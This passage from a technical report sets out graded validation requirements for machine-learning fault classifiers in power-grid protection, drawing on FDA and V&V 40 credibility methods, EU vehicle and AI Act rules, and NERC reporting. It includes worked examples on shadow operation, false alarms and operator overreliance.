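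Park and Lee rated 23 aspects of the model's credibility and applied the stricter requirements to both uses. The model matched bench tests to within 5% and predicted that extra holes would change performance by less than 0.2%. However, Park and Lee bench-tested only one loading condition and did not test the plates with extra holes, though they acknowledge that doing so would have provided complementary evidence. The standard therefore makes a developer's choices visible but does not guarantee that they are strict. Neither V&V 40 nor the FDA sets a minimum number of tests for a given risk.

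The FDA guidance covers models built from physical laws and excludes pure machine learning. The webinar mentions hybrids, including a learned model trained on the output of a physics-based one, which is how most fault classifiers are trained. The guidance covers only the physics-based part of a hybrid, so it would help a utility assess the grid simulator but not the classifier.

In January 2025, the FDA proposed a similar approach for AI models that support decisions about drugs. In one of its examples, a model decides which patients in a drug trial go home and which stay in hospital for monitoring. The FDA rates both influence and consequence as high, because the model alone determines where a patient goes and the drug's side effect can be fatal, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement*. A classifier that trips a line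 by itself would get the same ratings.

### Self-driving cars: no approval on simulation alone

Under the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, manufacturers of fully automated vehicles may use simulation, track tests and road tests, but approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests. In one of these, the car must not brake hard for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole cover or a small branch. Most simulated tests of fault classifiers include no equivalent check for false alarms.

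The manufacturer must also show that its simulation is credible. It has to document the simulation's assumptions and limits, list the scenarios in which it compared simulated and real results, and identify the inputs that affect the results most. It must add safety margins where the results are uncertain and justify the mismatch it tolerates between simulation and reality. The regulation gives no figure for an acceptable mismatch, so the manufacturer proposes one and the authority judges it. The authority may also run physical tests to check the whole set of simulation tools.

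After approval, the manufacturer must report serious incidents without delay. Once a year, it must also show that the cars' performance on the road is consistent with what it claimed before release. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added requirements for automated valet parking in March 2026 but left the rules on simulation unchanged.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. Manufacturers must test the cars on tracks and real roads, monitor them after release, and show that their virtual test tools meet credibility criteria. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), they must also write a safety case, a documented argument that the system can drive safely. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a late amendment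 proposed requiring them to state the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

Regulation No. 185, one of the two UN texts, cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

### What binds the grid

The EU's AI Act could apply directly to a fault classifier. Its list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, includes AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. A safety component performs a safety function, or endangers people or property if it fails. This definition probably covers a classifier that trips lines but not a program that sorts recordings afterwards. The Act also exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks.

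Which systems count as high-risk is still unsettled. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, also clarifies parts of the Act's scope, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

The Act requires the training and test data of a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the setting in which customers will use the system. The system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must state that level in the instructions.

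These duties allow training on simulated faults, but a provider would struggle to argue that simulated data represent a grid without some field records from that grid. The Act does not say how many records are enough or what accuracy is appropriate. For electricity supply, it lets providers assess their own compliance, so an outside body may never examine that argument.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the same date for stand-alone high-risk systems.

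In North America, NERC's misoperation reporting should also cover learned relays, because a false trip counts as a misoperation whatever logic caused it. However, this reporting applies only after a failure. In 2023, Hu and colleagues advised designers to plan for NERC compliance tests of AI systems as a future requirement.

No protection-specific rule defines the evidence required before a learned model enters service. Oelhaf and colleagues wrote in 2026 that machine-learning protection, unlike conventional relays, has no established basis for testing, auditing or certification. They propose that every study specify the protection task, the grid, the measurements, the timing, the target labels, the training and validation procedure, and the outputs. This would make a good context-of-use statement for a classifier, but it is a format for reporting evidence and does not define which results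 are good enough.

### Shadow operation

Shadow operation means running a model on live data and logging its decisions without acting on them, so its errors don't affect the grid. It tests the classifier with the actual instrument transformers, wiring and communication delays at the site where it will be used. Engineers then examine every case in which the classifier's decision differed from the existing relay's.

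The right length for a shadow period depends more on events than on months, so a utility should set a minimum number of faults and switching operations as well as a minimum duration. It should also keep the model unchanged throughout. Hu and colleagues note that a classifier trained on one line's own records may need retraining whenever the grid's layout or operating conditions change. Such a model may never complete a long shadow period without being retrained.

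Shadow operation leaves some problems hidden. If both the classifier and the relay miss a fault, the log shows nothing unusual. The classifier's decisions have no effect on the grid, so the utility does not learn what would happen after a trip it triggered. And if operators never see the output, nobody finds out whether they would trust it too much.

### Graded requirements for five uses

The requirements below apply the V&V 40 method to the evidence on grid classifiers. They are not a standard, and no regulator has endorsed them. The numbers are judgements, which a utility should adjust to its own grid. Each row requires its own simulated tests as well as those in the rows above it. Each error limit is an upper bound at 95% confidence, given with the number of events needed to meet it if the model makes no errors.

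| Use | Influence / consequence | Simulated tests | Labelled field records from sites not used in training | Shadow operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting records after an event | Low / low | Held-out cases, scored by fault type | About 100 records | One month alongside manual sorting |
| Advising an operator | Medium / medium | Harmless switching, missing signals, changed grid conditions | 3 sites; misses below 10% (29 faults) | 6 months, including the storm season |
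| Sending a crew | High / medium | High-resistance faults, errors in fault location | 3 sites; misses below 5% (59 faults) | 1 year |
| Blocking or allowing reclosing | High / medium to high | Breaker operation, on the real relay hardware | 5 sites; premature permission to reclose below 1% (299 arcs) | 1 year and at least 59 reclosing decisions across all relays |
| Tripping a line | High / high | All type tests for a conventional relay | 10 sites; misses below 1% (299 faults); false trips below 1% for each common harmless event (299 of each) | 99 relay-years without a false trip, including 1 year on the line itself |

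The second table covers what happens once the model is in use.

| Use | Independent fallback | Monitoring | Withdraw the model if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting records after an event | Original recordings, all kept | Experts recheck 50 random records every quarter | Errors clearly exceed those in the field test |
| Advising an operator | Relay and breaker signals, still on display | Log each suggestion and what the operator did | False alerts outnumber correct ones, or operators often follow wrong advice |
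| Sending a crew | Patrols and customer reports | Compare with what crews find and with faults reported by others | The utility leaves a known hazard unattended because of the model |
| Blocking or allowing reclosing | A conventional timer, and ordinary protection that can trip again | Review every reclosing decision | It permits one reclosure onto a fault |
| Tripping a line | A conventional relay with separate measurements that can trip alone | Review every trip and every disagreement with the relay | It causes one false trip or misses one fault without a clear explanation |

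The field records must come from new sites because classifiers can do much worse there, as the DECODE project's did on French recordings. For sorting, 100 records are enough for a rough estimate. If the classifier gets 90 right, its true accuracy is probably within about six percentage points of 90%. The quarterly check must include recordings that the model labelled harmless, since nobody would otherwise open them. If a designer later trains another model on the sorted records, the labels need a stricter check because the second model would learn the first one's mistakes.

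Crews provide unusually good labels because they see the damage, but at first they see only the places where the model sent them. If the model finds only half of all fallen conductors but never raises a false alarm, the crews' reports will make it look perfect. The utility therefore also has to count the faults it learned about from customers and patrols.

For reclosing, the evidence required depends on what the model is allowed to do. Wrongly blocking a reclosure does less harm than wrongly permitting an early one, so a utility could first let the model block reclosures, and let it permit earlier reclosing only after it has been tested on the 299 recorded arcs.

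The requirement of 299 faults for tripping assumes that the conventional relay can still trip the line regardless of the classifier's output. A missed fault then matters only if the relay misses it too. The main danger is a false trip, which is why the requirement includes 99 relay-years without one. If the classifier replaces the relay, or if the relay can trip only when the classifier also detects a fault, a miss may leave the fault in place. A miss-rate limit of 0.1% is then more appropriate, which takes 2,995 faults without a miss to demonstrate.

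If a model that trips breakers makes even one error, withdrawing it causes little disruption as long as the conventional relay stays in service. The model goes back to shadow operation while engineers look for the cause. It should also go back to shadow operation after retraining or a major change to the nearby grid, even without an error.

### An operator aid with an F1 of 0.98

Suppose a designer tests a classifier on 1,000 simulated faults and 1,000 simulated harmless disturbances. The classifier finds 980 faults and raises 20 false alarms, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.98. The designer offers it to a utility as an aid for control-room operators. The figures in this example are invented, except the misoperation rate at the end.

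The utility has about 60 faults and 6,000 harmless disturbances a year. Even if the classifier does as well in the field as in simulation, it will give about 59 correct alerts and 120 false ones. The F1 of 0.98 came from a test in which half the events were faults, and the utility can estimate the effect of its much lower fault rate before collecting any field data.

The utility next defines the context of use. The aid will tell an operator whether a disturbance was a fault and, if so, what type. The operator will also see the relay and breaker signals, and the rules for re-energizing a line will stay the same. Influence and consequence are therefore both medium.

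On 120 labelled faults from three other utilities, the classifier misses six, a recall of 95%. The upper limit on its miss rate is just under 10%, which meets the requirement for an operator aid. Six months of shadow operation follow, with 30 faults and 3,000 harmless disturbances. The classifier finds 28 of the faults but also raises 90 false alarms, giving an F1 of 0.38. Fewer than one alert in four is correct, so operators would soon learn to ignore it.

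Few of the false alarms in the logs coincided with a breaker opening. The utility therefore narrows the context of use, so that the aid displays a result only after a breaker has opened. Because it chose this rule from the logs, it needs new data to test the rule. In a second six months, the aid gives 29 correct alerts and three false ones. The utility can now reasonably put the aid in the control room, though the aid has become less useful. It can help explain why a breaker opened, but it can no longer warn of a fault that the relays missed.

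The designer then proposes that the same classifier trip a line. The rule that made the aid acceptable no longer works, because the classifier would have to decide before any breaker opens. It would again raise false alarms on 3% of harmless disturbances. If the line has 50 of these a year, the classifier will disconnect it needlessly about 1.5 times a year. That is about 50 times the rate for North American circuits and large transformers, which average at most one misoperation every 33 years.

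To match that rate, the classifier could trip falsely at most once in every 1,650 disturbances. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 4,950 disturbances without a false trip, or 99 years of operation on lines like this one. The classifier also fails the 1% limit on missed faults, since it missed six of 120, or 5%.

The utility should reject the proposal, but it can keep the aid and log the results that the aid does not display. If the designer improves the classifier, the utility can run the new version in the background on the same signals and gradually collect the missing evidence.

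### Faults that nobody detects today

A strict limit on misses can keep a useful tool out of service. High-impedance faults, such as a live conductor lying on the ground, are the clearest case. Suppose that ten such faults a year escape detection on a utility's network, and that a new detector would find six of them and raise 30 false alarms. Its 40% miss rate would far exceed the 5% limit, but if the utility rejected it, all ten faults would still go undetected.

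The limit on misses should not apply when a model only adds alarms to existing protection and no other device detects the fault. The alternative is then doing nothing, so the utility should ask whether finding six live conductors is worth 36 visits. It probably is. The utility still needs a reliable estimate of the false alarms, which it can get from ordinary operation.

This exception has limits. Nobody knows how many faults go undetected, so the utility cannot calculate how many the new detector misses. Field records come mostly from devices that responded to a fault or other event, so they leave out the faults that went undetected. Utilities have staged faults on various surfaces to collect data for new detectors, but Hu and colleagues write that such tests are expensive and slow, can endanger the system, and are becoming less common. False alarms also take crews away from known hazards.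 The exception should not extend to automatic tripping, because each false alarm would then cut off customers.

### Events too rare to test

Some faults are too rare for any realistic programme to collect 299 field records of them. Three-phase faults are one example on many grids, and a particular combination of fault, switching and equipment outage may occur only once. If every use required field evidence for every event, no learned model could qualify, and neither could most conventional relays.

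A utility can accept the classifier only for the fault types that the field records cover and leave the rest to the conventional relay. It can also use physical reasoning where the physics is simple, for example to check whether a classifier with a few understandable inputs would respond to a three-phase fault near the relay.

However, a written restriction to tested conditions does not stop the classifier from acting in other conditions. A classifier with a fixed list of labels assigns one to every signal, even an unfamiliar one, and may trip the line based on that label. The restriction protects against missed faults only if the relay can trip without the classifier. To prevent false trips, the utility would need a separate check that disables the classifier in untested conditions, and it would have to test that check too. The utility should also record who accepted the remaining, unmeasured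 risk and why.

### Advice that operators always follow

The requirements for an operator aid are lower because the operator is expected to catch some of its mistakes, but that may not happen. An operator who has seen 99 correct suggestions in a row has little reason to question the next one, especially during a storm with dozens of alarms on the screen. A more accurate aid also gives the operator less practice in finding its errors.

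A utility should rate the model's influence by how operators respond to its suggestions, whatever the product's label. It can measure this in a training simulator by giving operators some wrong suggestions along with the usual relay and breaker signals, and counting how many they follow. If operators follow most of the wrong suggestions, the model's influence is high, and the model should meet the requirements for an automatic system that takes the same action. The utility can also ask operators to record their own judgement before they see the model's.

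The AI Act takes a weaker approach. It requires providers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Awareness alone may not stop a tired operator from doing so.

The measurements also have weaknesses. Operators in a training simulator know it is a test and will probably be more suspicious than usual. Recording a judgement first takes time, which an operator may not have when a line is overloading. Habits also change over months of use, so a utility would have to repeat the test and compare the results with the log of real decisions. If the aid is good, that log will contain few wrong suggestions, so it may take years to show whether operators still notice them.
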